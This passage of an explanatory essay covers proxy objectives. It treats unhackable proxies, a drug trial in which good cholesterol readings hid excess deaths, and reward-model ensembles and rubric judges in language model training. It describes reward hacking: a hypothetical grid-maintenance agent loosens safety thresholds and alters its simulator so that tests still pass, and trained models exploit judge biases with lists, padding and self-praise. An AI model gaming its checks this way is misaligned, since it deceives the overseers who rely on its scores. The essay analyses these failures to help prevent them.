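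### Proxies that never reverse the truth

An incomplete list can still be safe if what it omits is small enough. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy "unhackable" if it never ranks one policy (a rule for how an agent acts) strictly above another that is truly better. In their example, a robot can clean any of three rooms, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it prefers a robot that cleans just the attic to one that cleans both other rooms.

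Weak Pareto can be safe even where a sum of the same criteria isn't. Suppose a robot cleans a house with five rooms, each worth 1 when clean, and the owner lists three of them as separate criteria. A policy that beats another on all three criteria cleans all three listed rooms, while the other cleans at most the two unlisted ones, so weak Pareto ranks them correctly. The sum of the three criteria would wrongly rank a policy that cleans one listed room above a policy that cleans both unlisted rooms.

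This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans each listed room one day in ten beats a robot that always cleans the two unlisted rooms on all three criteria, although its average value is 0.3 a day and the other's is 2. Skalse et al. prove more generally that if the agent can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as true value does, or if all policies tie in one of the two rankings. They also prove that this holds when only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy are considered. For a finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, however, a less trivial unhackable proxy always exists.

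Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict, since one reversed pair makes a proxy hackable even if no optimizer would ever come across it. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a proxy hackable if it correlates with true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving, but optimizing it leads to less true reward than that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict. If the law guaranteed three hours of play, the school would end up with 4.5 hours each of reading and arithmetic and a true value of 4.11, up from 3.99 at the start. The final timetable would therefore not count as hacking by the newer standard, even though the last half hour added to each subject did harm.

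### When a better proxy would take too much information

Good scores can also hide losses other than the depletion of a shared resource. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Both measures look good while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

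The designers could patch this flaw, but Marklund and his co-authors argue that there are too many possible flaws to list in advance. They compare two baselines. An agent that acts without information does little harm, as when a robot with an untrained neural network falls over. A very capable agent that pursues an arbitrary goal may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They call an outcome catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between these baselines.

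Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the information about true reward, in bits, that a proxy must contain to keep a fully capable agent above the threshold:

$$I \geq \frac{1}{p}\, D(v \,\|\, \varepsilon).$$

Here $p$ is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which the agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. The threshold is $v$, and $\varepsilon$ is the average true reward from pursuing an arbitrary goal, plus half its standard deviation. $D$ measures how much a coin that lands heads with probability $v$ differs from one that lands heads with probability $\varepsilon$. The bound grows when safe outcomes are rare, and when the designer must provide for many of them because any one may prove unattainable.

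How worrying this is depends on the values assumed. With $v = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $p$ at one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is no obstacle. Marklund and colleagues get much larger figures for the coding agent because they suppose that one outcome might take terabytes to specify and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But a designer doesn't have to describe a safe outcome in full if many others would also be safe. The requirement is prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare or almost never attainable.

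The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about a similar one. A second version lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. People's values are surely more regular than either version assumes, and the paper leaves other forms of generalization to later work.

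A weaker agent can do better with the same imperfect proxy. Under a mild condition, Marklund and colleagues prove that however few bits the designer can convey, some proxy and some limited amount of optimization beats the best uninformed behavior. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The school's first step is an example, since moving two hours out of play helped but moving four did not. The law guarantees that a suitable limit exists but gives the designer no way to find it from the proxy's scores. Marklund and colleagues expect that updating the proxy as the agent acts would help, as it does in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but they do not establish when this would be enough to avert catastrophe.

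## Torcetrapib: two better cholesterol readings and more deaths

The school's timetable got worse because reading and arithmetic took their extra hours from play. A drug can improve two measurements and still do harm without such a trade-off, because it may have other effects on the body. Torcetrapib, a pill that Pfizer developed against heart disease, raised "good" HDL cholesterol and lowered "bad" LDL cholesterol, but patients who took it died at a higher rate than those who didn't.

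Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, report the trial that revealed this, called ILLUMINATE. They randomly assigned 15,067 patients to take atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol-lowering drug, with either torcetrapib or a placebo. After a year on torcetrapib, patients' HDL had risen by 72.1% and their LDL had fallen by 24.9%. Further results come from the American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) and, for the deaths, from Armitage, Holmes and Preiss (2019), in *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events*:

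| | Torcetrapib and atorvastatin | Atorvastatin and placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 7,533 | 7,534 |
| Change in HDL at 12 months | +34.2 mg/dL | +0.5 mg/dL |
| Change in LDL at 12 months | −21.5 mg/dL | +0.9 mg/dL |
| Patients with a major cardiovascular event | 6.2% | 5.0% |
| Deaths from any cause | 93 | 59 |

A major cardiovascular event meant death from coronary heart disease, a non-fatal heart attack, a stroke, or a hospital stay for unstable angina. The hazard ratio was 1.25, so at any given time a patient on torcetrapib was about 25% more likely to have a first event. The hazard ratio for death was 1.58.

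The researchers had planned to follow the patients for about four and a half years. On 1 December 2006, the safety monitoring board counted 82 deaths on torcetrapib against 51 without it, according to Pink Sheet's *Pfizer Terminates Torcetrapib Program* (2006), and Pfizer announced the next day that it was ending the program. Earlier that week, a Pfizer executive had told investors that the company was preparing to apply for approval, as Patient Care Online reported.

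Doctors would probably not have noticed the harm in ordinary practice. Torcetrapib caused about 12 extra events per 1,000 patients over a year and a half, so a doctor with 50 such patients would have seen, on average, fewer than one extra event, and excellent blood results in all 50 patients.

### Why doctors trusted both readings

Large randomized trials show that lowering LDL by about 40 mg/dL for four to five years prevents about a fifth of coronary events and strokes, according to *Randomized Evaluation of the Effects of Anacetrapib through Lipid-modification (REVEAL)*. The case for raising HDL rested mostly on observational studies. Armitage and colleagues cite studies in which people with about 15 mg/dL more HDL had a 22% lower risk of coronary heart disease. These studies compared people who already had different HDL levels, so they didn't show what happens when a drug raises someone's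 HDL.

Torcetrapib blocks a protein called CETP, which moves cholesterol out of HDL particles and into LDL and similar particles. Blocking it leaves more cholesterol in HDL and less in LDL. The idea of blocking CETP came from Japanese families who had very high HDL and somewhat low LDL because mutations left them without working CETP. Blocking CETP also protected rabbits' arteries in several experiments.

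One chemical action therefore improved both readings, so their agreement mainly confirmed that torcetrapib blocks CETP and was no evidence about anything else the drug might do. The reasons for trusting the two readings didn't conflict, since lower LDL and higher HDL could both have been good for the heart, so this isn't spurious unanimity in Mongin's sense.

### Blood pressure and aldosterone

Systolic blood pressure rose by 5.4 mmHg in patients taking torcetrapib and by 0.9 mmHg in those not taking it. Patients on the drug also had more aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt and lose potassium. In an editorial on the trial, Rader (2007) argued that such effects probably contributed to the extra cardiovascular events and deaths, since aldosterone can damage blood vessels directly as well as raise blood pressure.

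Later laboratory work supported this explanation. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* (Nurmohamed, Ditmarsch and Kastelein, 2021) reports that torcetrapib made adrenal cells produce more aldosterone and cortisol. The side effects also appeared in animals that have no CETP, so they can't have come from blocking it.

The explanation is still incomplete. Patients whose systolic pressure rose by 2.5 mmHg or less died more often than those whose pressure rose more (1.5% against 0.9%), the opposite of what one would expect if higher blood pressure caused the deaths. This comparison isn't randomized, and blood pressure may have been falling in patients who were already dying. Deaths were also more common among patients whose potassium fell, which fits the aldosterone explanation better. Barter, Rye and colleagues (2012), in *Relationship between atorvastatin dose and the harm caused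 by torcetrapib*, found the harm only in patients on the lowest dose of atorvastatin, 10 mg, which neither explanation obviously predicts.

Heart disease didn't account for all the extra deaths. Forty patients on torcetrapib died from other causes, compared with 20 patients not taking it. Infections killed nine patients on torcetrapib and none in the other group. In 2007, Barter and his co-authors described the mechanism as unknown and couldn't rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful.

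Brody, Sitlani and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data*, looked for the mechanism in blood samples taken before and three months into treatment. They selected 95 proteins that had changed on torcetrapib, apparently for reasons unrelated to cholesterol, and used genetic data to estimate how such changes affect health. Six of the proteins affected blood pressure, and the changes in four of them predicted the rise that the trial had recorded. Four out of six isn't much better than chance, and the researchers already knew what the trial had found. They suggest that the method could screen new drugs before thousands of people take them, but it would then have to predict harms that nobody yet knows about.

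Measuring blood pressure required no new method. Nurmohamed and colleagues write that short phase 2 studies had already indicated that torcetrapib raised it. MDedge quoted one commentator who thought the earlier trials might have missed a clear signal because their participants were relatively healthy. Two other trials, which used ultrasound to examine patients' arteries, found blood pressure increases of 2.8 and 5.4 mmHg, but they ran alongside ILLUMINATE and their results appeared only after it had closed.

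The criteria agreed only if the list was limited to readings that counted as evidence of benefit. With blood pressure included, torcetrapib won on two criteria and lost on one, so weak Pareto didn't apply. (OpenAI left a warning from testers out of a similar count before a ChatGPT update in April 2025.) But including blood pressure would not have settled the choice. Someone who weighed a rise of about 5 mmHg against a 25% fall in LDL and a 72% rise in HDL might well have chosen torcetrapib anyway, especially if the rise in pressure was partly a sign of other damage from aldosterone.

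### The surrogate paradox

Medical researchers call a reading such as LDL a surrogate endpoint when it stands in for an outcome that takes longer to observe. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, define the surrogate paradox as a case in which a treatment has a positive effect on the surrogate, which has a positive effect on the true outcome, yet the treatment has a negative effect on the true outcome. Knowing that the first two effects are positive is therefore not enough to predict whether the treatment helps.

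Suppose 1,000 patients take a drug that improves a blood reading and 1,000 similar patients don't. A good reading lowers the risk of a heart attack by four percentage points, but the drug also raises the risk for everyone who takes it by three points through a separate effect.

| | Heart attacks with a good reading | Heart attacks with a poor reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the drug | 30 of 500 (6%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | 80 |
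| With the drug | 72 of 800 (9%) | 26 of 200 (13%) | 98 |

The drug raises the number of good readings from 500 to 800, and patients with good readings do better whether or not they take it. The drug would have reduced heart attacks from 80 to 68 if it had no side effect, but the side effect brings the number to 98.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* sets out three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed in 2013 for judging this danger:

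- Might the treatment harm the outcome directly, by a path that doesn't go through the surrogate?
- Might the surrogate and the outcome go together only because something else affects both?
- Might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it?

The drug in the table fails on the direct path. The last question is easier to overlook, because a treatment can fail it without having any side effects. Suppose a drug turns a poor reading into a good one in 70 of 100 patients, but the reading makes no difference to their survival. In the other 30, it turns a good reading into a poor one, and they die as a result. Good readings increase from 30 to 70, and a good reading does save lives on average, but the drug causes 30 deaths.

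*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives conditions that together rule out the paradox. Let $S^1$ and $Y^1$ be a patient's surrogate and outcome with the treatment, and $S^0$ and $Y^0$ the same without it. Higher numbers are better for both.

- C1: in each group, patients with a better surrogate are more likely to have a good outcome, so $P(Y^a > y \mid S^a = s)$ increases with $s$, where $a$ is 0 or 1.
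- C2: the treatment improves the surrogate, so $P(S^1 > s) \geq P(S^0 > s)$ for every $s$.
- C3: among patients with the same surrogate value, those who had the treatment do at least as well, so $P(Y^1 > y \mid S^1 = s) \geq P(Y^0 > y \mid S^0 = s)$ for every $s$.

In the proof, C3 implies that treated patients do at least as well as untreated patients would with the same spread of surrogate values. C1 and C2 imply that untreated patients would do no worse with that better spread than with their own. So the treated group does at least as well overall as the untreated group. In the table, C1 and C2 hold but C3 fails, because patients with a good reading have a 9% risk with the drug and a 6% risk without it.

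Weak Pareto depends only on whether each surrogate improved, which is roughly C2. Data from earlier patients can support C1, but C3 depends on what happens to people who take the new drug, and a trial that records only surrogates can't show that. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) offers conditions that researchers can test using observed data, but testing them still requires outcome data from some source.

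More surrogates would help if they covered the path that does the damage, which a second blood test for cholesterol wouldn't. *Criteria for Multiple Surrogates* (Luo, Cai and Geng, 2019) extends the problem to several surrogates. C3 would then compare patients who match on every reading. If blood pressure were one of those readings, a harm that works entirely through blood pressure would no longer violate C3. The drug would violate C2 for blood pressure instead, and the criteria would visibly conflict. Adding such surrogates is the medical counterpart of making a list of criteria exhaustive.

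Trials had exposed such a failure before ILLUMINATE. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which often precede cardiac death. Regulators approved it on that basis, but later trials found that it increased cardiac deaths.

### Whether HDL protects the heart

HDL and heart disease may be linked by a common cause, a possibility VanderWeele raises. High CETP activity lowers HDL and raises LDL, so people with low HDL could have more heart disease even if only their LDL did the damage. In that case, HDL would be a marker of risk, and raising it would not by itself reduce heart disease.

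Geneticists can separate the two possibilities by Mendelian randomization, which treats the gene variants people inherit as a natural experiment. Nurmohamed and colleagues report that variants in genes other than CETP that change HDL alone show no association with heart disease. Armitage and colleagues describe a study of more than 150,000 Chinese adults in which CETP variants raised HDL strongly without lowering LDL. People with these variants had about as many vascular events as other people (odds ratio 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.04). In other studies, CETP variants that do lower LDL are associated with less heart disease, roughly in proportion to the reduction in apolipoprotein B (apoB), a protein found on LDL and other particles that clog arteries.

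The two proxies therefore seem to have failed in different ways. Raising HDL probably did nothing for the heart, so it would have been a poor reason to take torcetrapib even if the drug had no side effects. Lowering LDL probably did help, but the drug also did harm that neither reading measured, and this outweighed the benefit. On this evidence, only LDL fits the definition by Chen and colleagues, which requires the surrogate to affect the outcome. HDL fits the looser definition in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, which requires only an association.

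*High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that side effects could not explain torcetrapib's failure. If the original theory was right, the side effects must have cancelled a 25% benefit from lower LDL and a 75% benefit from higher HDL before doing any net harm, which the paper considers highly unlikely. This is a good argument against the original theory, but a weaker one against side effects as the explanation, because they had much less benefit to cancel if HDL has no effect. By the usual rule for LDL, a fall of about 22 mg/dL should prevent about 12% of events over several years, and fewer in the first year and a half.

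### Later drugs that block CETP

Three more drugs of the same class reached large outcome trials. Armitage and colleagues compare them with torcetrapib, giving the changes in blood readings relative to placebo:

| Drug | HDL | Reported LDL | ApoB | Events with drug | Events with placebo | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | +70% | −28% | −15% | 6.2% | 5.0% | 1.25 |
| Dalcetrapib | +27% | 0% | 0% | 8.3% | 8.0% | 1.04 |
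| Evacetrapib | +132% | −37% | −19% | 12.9% | 12.8% | 1.01 |
| Anacetrapib | +104% | −41% | −18% | 10.8% | 11.8% | 0.91 |

The last three raised systolic pressure by only 0.6 to 1.2 mmHg, and none of them increased deaths as torcetrapib had. Blocking CETP is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of torcetrapib's harm.

The dalcetrapib trial comes closest to testing HDL alone, because the drug left LDL and apoB unchanged. Armitage and colleagues calculate that the drug might have prevented about 11% of events if HDL protected the heart. The confidence interval for its hazard ratio, 0.93 to 1.16, excludes a benefit of that size. They still call the trial inconclusive, partly because it stopped early and partly because the patients had just had an acute coronary episode, when changes in cholesterol may have less effect.

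Evacetrapib is harder to interpret because it improved both cholesterol readings but did not reduce cardiovascular events. Armitage and colleagues think the fall in apoB might have cut events by 9%, which they describe as comfortably within the trial's margin of error. But a 9% cut is a ratio of 0.91, just outside their reported interval of 0.92 to 1.11. Their other explanation, that the trial ended too early, is more convincing. It lasted little more than two years, while the benefit of anacetrapib appeared only in the third and fourth years of its trial.

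Anacetrapib did reduce major coronary events, by 9% over about four years in REVEAL, a trial of 30,449 patients. Armitage and colleagues find that the fall in apoB accounts for the whole reduction, so doubling patients' HDL seems to have added little or nothing. Nurmohamed and colleagues report that the absolute benefit doubled during more than two years of further follow-up. Merck, the manufacturer, still decided not to apply for approval. The drug accumulates in body fat, and researchers could detect it in some patients' blood years after treatment ended.

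REVEAL also exposed an error in the LDL reading. The usual test showed a 41% fall, but a more accurate method, used on a subgroup, showed only 17%. Common methods seem to overstate how much strong CETP blockers lower LDL when it is already low. The same error may have affected ILLUMINATE, where LDL, calculated with a standard formula, fell by 28% relative to placebo but apoB fell by only 15%. The fall in LDL was thus a sound reason to expect some benefit, though probably less than the figures suggested.

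Whatever its value for predicting heart disease, HDL may be useful for predicting diabetes. Nurmohamed and colleagues report that 960 patients on CETP blockers developed diabetes in the four trials, compared with 1,086 on placebo, and suggest that higher HDL may be the reason. Since all the drugs but dalcetrapib also changed LDL, the trials alone can't show that HDL was responsible.

Obicetrapib, the newest drug in the class, has already reached patients because it lowers LDL. Its developer, NewAmsterdam Pharma (2025), reported that the drug lowered LDL by 32.6% after 84 days and by 24.0% after a year, relative to placebo. The European Commission approved it in September 2026 (Menarini and NewAmsterdam Pharma, *Menarini Group and NewAmsterdam Pharma Receive European Commission Approval for Ubeslo*, 2026). The British regulator, the MHRA, followed in November (*Obicetrapib approved to lower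 LDL-cholesterol in adults with primary hypercholesterolaemia*, 2026).

Early results for obicetrapib are encouraging but based on few cardiovascular events. MarketBeat's *NewAmsterdam Pharma Maps Obicetrapib Strategy as PREVAIL Interim Nears* cites 21% fewer events over one year in one of NewAmsterdam's trials. *Impact of Obicetrapib on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events in High-Risk Patients* (2025) pooled data on 2,884 patients, of whom only 123 had an event, according to ConsultantLive, compared with more than 800 in ILLUMINATE.

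Doctors have much better reasons to trust a CETP blocker that lowers LDL than they had in 2006, because the anacetrapib results showed that one can prevent heart disease. They still need to know what else obicetrapib does. PREVAIL, a trial of about 10,000 patients, is testing whether it prevents cardiovascular events. The European approval requires the company to submit the trial's final results, according to a summary of the company's filing in secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia; first approval worldwide* (2026). An independent board expects to review the interim data in the first quarter of 2027, and the trial may continue until the end of that year.

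## Reward-model ensembles and rubrics: requiring every score to agree

The PREVAIL trial can test obicetrapib by counting heart attacks. Language model developers have nothing comparable to count for most questions, so they train a reward model to score answers as human raters would. Optimizing for that score then exploits the reward model's mistakes. One remedy is to train several reward models and reward an answer only if all of them score it highly, in the hope that they won't all make the same mistake. This helps, but reward models share many of their mistakes.

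### Training against a reward model

To train a reward model, developers show raters two answers to the same prompt (the user's request) and record which one they prefer. They then fit a score $r$ using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer x to answer y depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x) - r(y))}}.$$

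If one answer scores a point higher than another, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that it is preferred, and a two-point lead raises this to 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt leaves the fit unchanged. That is harmless with one reward model, but the lowest of several scores means little if each model has its own zero point. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solve this by training their reward models to keep the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

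Developers can use the finished reward model in two ways. In best-of-n selection, they keep the highest-scoring of n answers. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They usually subtract from the score a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model.

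Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) note in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that the evidence of harm from this kind of training was anecdotal until Gao and colleagues measured it systematically. Their gold reward model, which stood in for human raters, had 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a curve slightly different from the one for best-of-n selection:

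$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. This curve peaks at about 37% of the distance at which the whole gain is lost, while the best-of-n curve peaks at 50%.

Larger proxies and more training data reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. The KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the original model, so in this experiment it worked much like stopping early.

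Gao and his co-authors blame the decline mainly on extremal Goodhart. For instance, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. They also point out that their setup leaves out another source of error, the gap between what the labels reward and what people want.

### Taking the lowest of several scores

Coste and his co-authors combined five reward models in three ways:

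- Mean: the average of the five scores.
- Worst case: the lowest of the five scores.
- Uncertainty-weighted: the average minus a multiple of the variance, so that disagreement lowers the reward.

Under the worst-case rule, an answer scores well only if every model scores it highly, so a bad answer gets a low score as long as at least one model doesn't overrate it.

The worst-case rule always respects weak Pareto. If every model scores x above y, the model that gives x its lowest score gives y an even lower one. The average also respects weak Pareto, but the uncertainty-weighted rule can violate it. Suppose two models give y scores of 1 and 1, and x scores of 2 and 8. Both score x higher. The average for x is 5 and the variance is 9, so subtracting half the variance leaves 0.5, which is below y's score of 1. Under this rule, wide disagreement about how good x is can outweigh unanimous agreement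 that x is better than y. The rule does not help when all the models overrate x by the same amount, because the variance is then zero.

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and trained smaller proxies on its labels. They also ran a version with a quarter of the labels wrong, because human raters often disagree. With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles raised the final gold score over a single reward model by up to about 30% when the labels were correct and up to about 75% when a quarter were wrong (70% in the abstract). With wrong labels, selecting by the ensemble's average score still led to overoptimization, but the gold score did not decline under the other two rules.

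Under reinforcement learning, these two rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced its performance. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found in its own experiments that one reward model with three output heads overoptimized less than an ordinary one and took fewer resources to train than three separate models.

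These gains are large given how little the models differed. Coste's five models started from the same pretrained language model and learned from the same data, differing only in the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples. But the wrong labels simulated disagreement among raters. They did not simulate a preference shared by all raters, which every reward model would have learned.

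### Five pretrainings and five fine-tunings

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much the source of diversity among reward models matters. They pretrained five language models on general text with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times on human preferences, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time.

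On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, the researchers measured how often the chosen summary beat one from the original language model, according to a larger reward model. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time on average. Averaging the scores of five models that differed only in fine-tuning raised this to 87.3%, and averaging those of five with different pretraining raised it to 90%. Taking the lowest score generally worked less well than the other ways of combining scores, although on this task it did slightly better than averaging when the reward models were smaller.

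The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data, so it might have shared the ensemble's errors. The researchers also checked with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those data, and found more reward hacking.

They then identified five undesirable patterns in the outputs that ensembles didn't prevent. In the preference data for the assistant task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning, lists made up about half of the answers, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members individually. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. When the reward was factual accuracy, the summaries instead became short and left out numbers, which reduced the number of details that could be wrong.

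In one example, every member of an ensemble gave a positive score to a long reply that didn't answer the user. The experiments on habits used the average score, so they don't show whether the worst-case rule would have stopped the lists, which only three members strongly encouraged. That rule probably wouldn't have stopped the short summaries, which every member encouraged.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement within an ensemble is a good guide to uncertainty near the line between good and bad answers, but not when answers are far from the training data. Optimization moves answers into that region, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

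### How much agreement is worth when errors are shared

A simple model shows why adding reward models brings diminishing returns. Suppose each one's score for an answer is $V + S + e$, where $V$ is the true value, $S$ is an error that all the reward models share, and $e$ is an error of that model's own. All these quantities are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of $n$ scores, $A$, has a variance of $2 + 1/n$, and its covariance with $V$ is 1. The expected true value per unit of average score is therefore

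$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(V, A)}{\mathrm{Var}(A)} = \frac{1}{2 + 1/n}.$$

Without the shared error, it would be $1/(1 + 1/n)$.

| Reward models | With shared error | Without shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 4/9 | 4/5 |
| Unlimited | 1/2 | 1 |

Going from one reward model to four raises the expected true value by a third, and adding more models can raise it by at most another eighth. Because the true value $V$ and the shared error $S$ enter every score in the same way, the scores cannot be used to separate them. On average, half of any advantage common to all the scores is shared error.

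In this version, agreement exaggerates gains but doesn't turn losses into apparent gains on average, because a higher score always means a higher expected true value. The sign can reverse only if $V$ and $S$ are correlated. The numerator then becomes $\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Cov}(V, S)$, which is negative only if $\mathrm{Cov}(V, S)$ is below $-\mathrm{Var}(V)$. An answer that is one unit better must then have, on average, a shared error more than one unit lower. This is possible only if the shared error varies more than the true value does.

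For example, suppose $S$ has a variance of 4 and a covariance of −1.5 with $V$. The expected true value per unit of score is then −1/6 with one reward model, −2/9 with four, and −1/4 in the limit. Adding models makes this value more negative because it removes random errors that had partly hidden the bias. Agreement hides a loss only when the bias is strong, and it will usually overstate a gain before the bias reaches that point.

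Much less optimization can cause the loss if the errors aren't normally distributed. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a true value of −2 but is full of padding that adds 20 points to every reward model's score. The other answers follow the original model, and there are enough reward models for their individual errors to average out.

| Answers to choose from | Chance that at least one is padded | Expected true value of the top scorer |
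|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.72 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.42 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | −2.00 |

The covariance between true value and shared error is only about −0.04 here, far from what a reversal requires in the normal model. Higher scores still go with higher true value, both among ordinary answers and across the whole population. But hard selection still selects the padded answer, and the worst-case rule accepts it because every model overrates it. In reinforcement learning, rewarding one padded answer makes others more likely, so padding doesn't have to arise by chance each time.

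New ratings of padded answers could correct the reward models. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model $k$ times during reinforcement learning would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score if the constants in their formula stayed the same. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warning that language models and their evaluators often converge on shared blind spots as they adapt to each other.

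### Correlated errors among AI judges

Developers now often use a general language model as the judge, with instructions on how to grade. Judges from different companies may still make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third by chance. On a leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

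More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In the set of 71, sharing a company raised a pair's agreement on wrong answers by only about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. In the larger set, sharing a company raised agreement by nearly 7 points. If a developer picks the most accurate judge from each of three companies, the judges' errors may therefore be less independent than the developer expects.

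Shared errors also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, less accurate models scored too high because their wrong answers counted as correct whenever that model had made the same mistake. Models more accurate than the one used as the key scored too low.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of two models as their agreement beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

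$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

They had nine judges grade 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Like Kim and colleagues, they found that errors became more alike as models improved. Both papers tested models that are now well behind the best, so the errors of current judges may be even more alike, but we can't tell from these data.

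Diverse scorers are still worth having. Goel and colleagues also trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, and the strong models gained more when the two were less alike. Together with the gains from varied pretraining, this is good evidence that different scorers can correct one another's individual mistakes. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes later work that combines specialized reward models to get more varied signals. There is much weaker evidence that diversity removes errors caused by shared training text or a shared idea of what a good answer looks like. Disagreement among judges is a useful warning for a developer, but a heavily optimized answer still needs checking when they all agree.

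### Many criteria, one judge

Developers can add criteria instead of judges. A rubric lists what an answer to a particular prompt should contain, and a judge marks each item as met or unmet. The reward is the weighted share of items met. Weak Pareto applies only if one answer meets every criterion and the other meets none. But a rubric also follows a stronger version of the rule, which ranks one answer above another if it meets all the criteria the other meets and at least one more.

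A long rubric can look like a large panel of judges, even though one judge usually marks all the items in a single response. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained a model on medical rubrics with a weaker judge and periodically had a stronger judge grade its answers to other medical questions. Both judges' scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

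Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in either judge couldn't make one score fall while the other rose. They acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might have changed along with the answers, but the answers had also become more uniform, which suggests that the model had learned a template.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as true reward plus bias plus noise, which is almost the same as $V + S + e$. They tested how a known bias affects training by adding a bonus for certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a particular format. The model exploited the bonus in six of eight experiments. On a health benchmark, it scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

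The model exploited a bias sooner if the rewarded feature had often accompanied good answers early in training. On one dataset, it began exploiting favored words, which were slightly more common in successful answers, around step 116. It began exploiting self-praise, which was less common in successful answers, around step 478. A positive correlation between the rewarded feature and quality makes a score more reliable for ordinary answers. Six cases are too few to settle whether it also leads the model to exploit the bias sooner, but it may.

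Yang and colleagues propose dropping a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no trick earns a reward every time. This raised the stronger judge's average score late in training by up to 3 points on medical questions and 7 on science questions. The score still declined, but more slowly, falling by 16 to 18 points instead of 21.5 in the largest science experiment.

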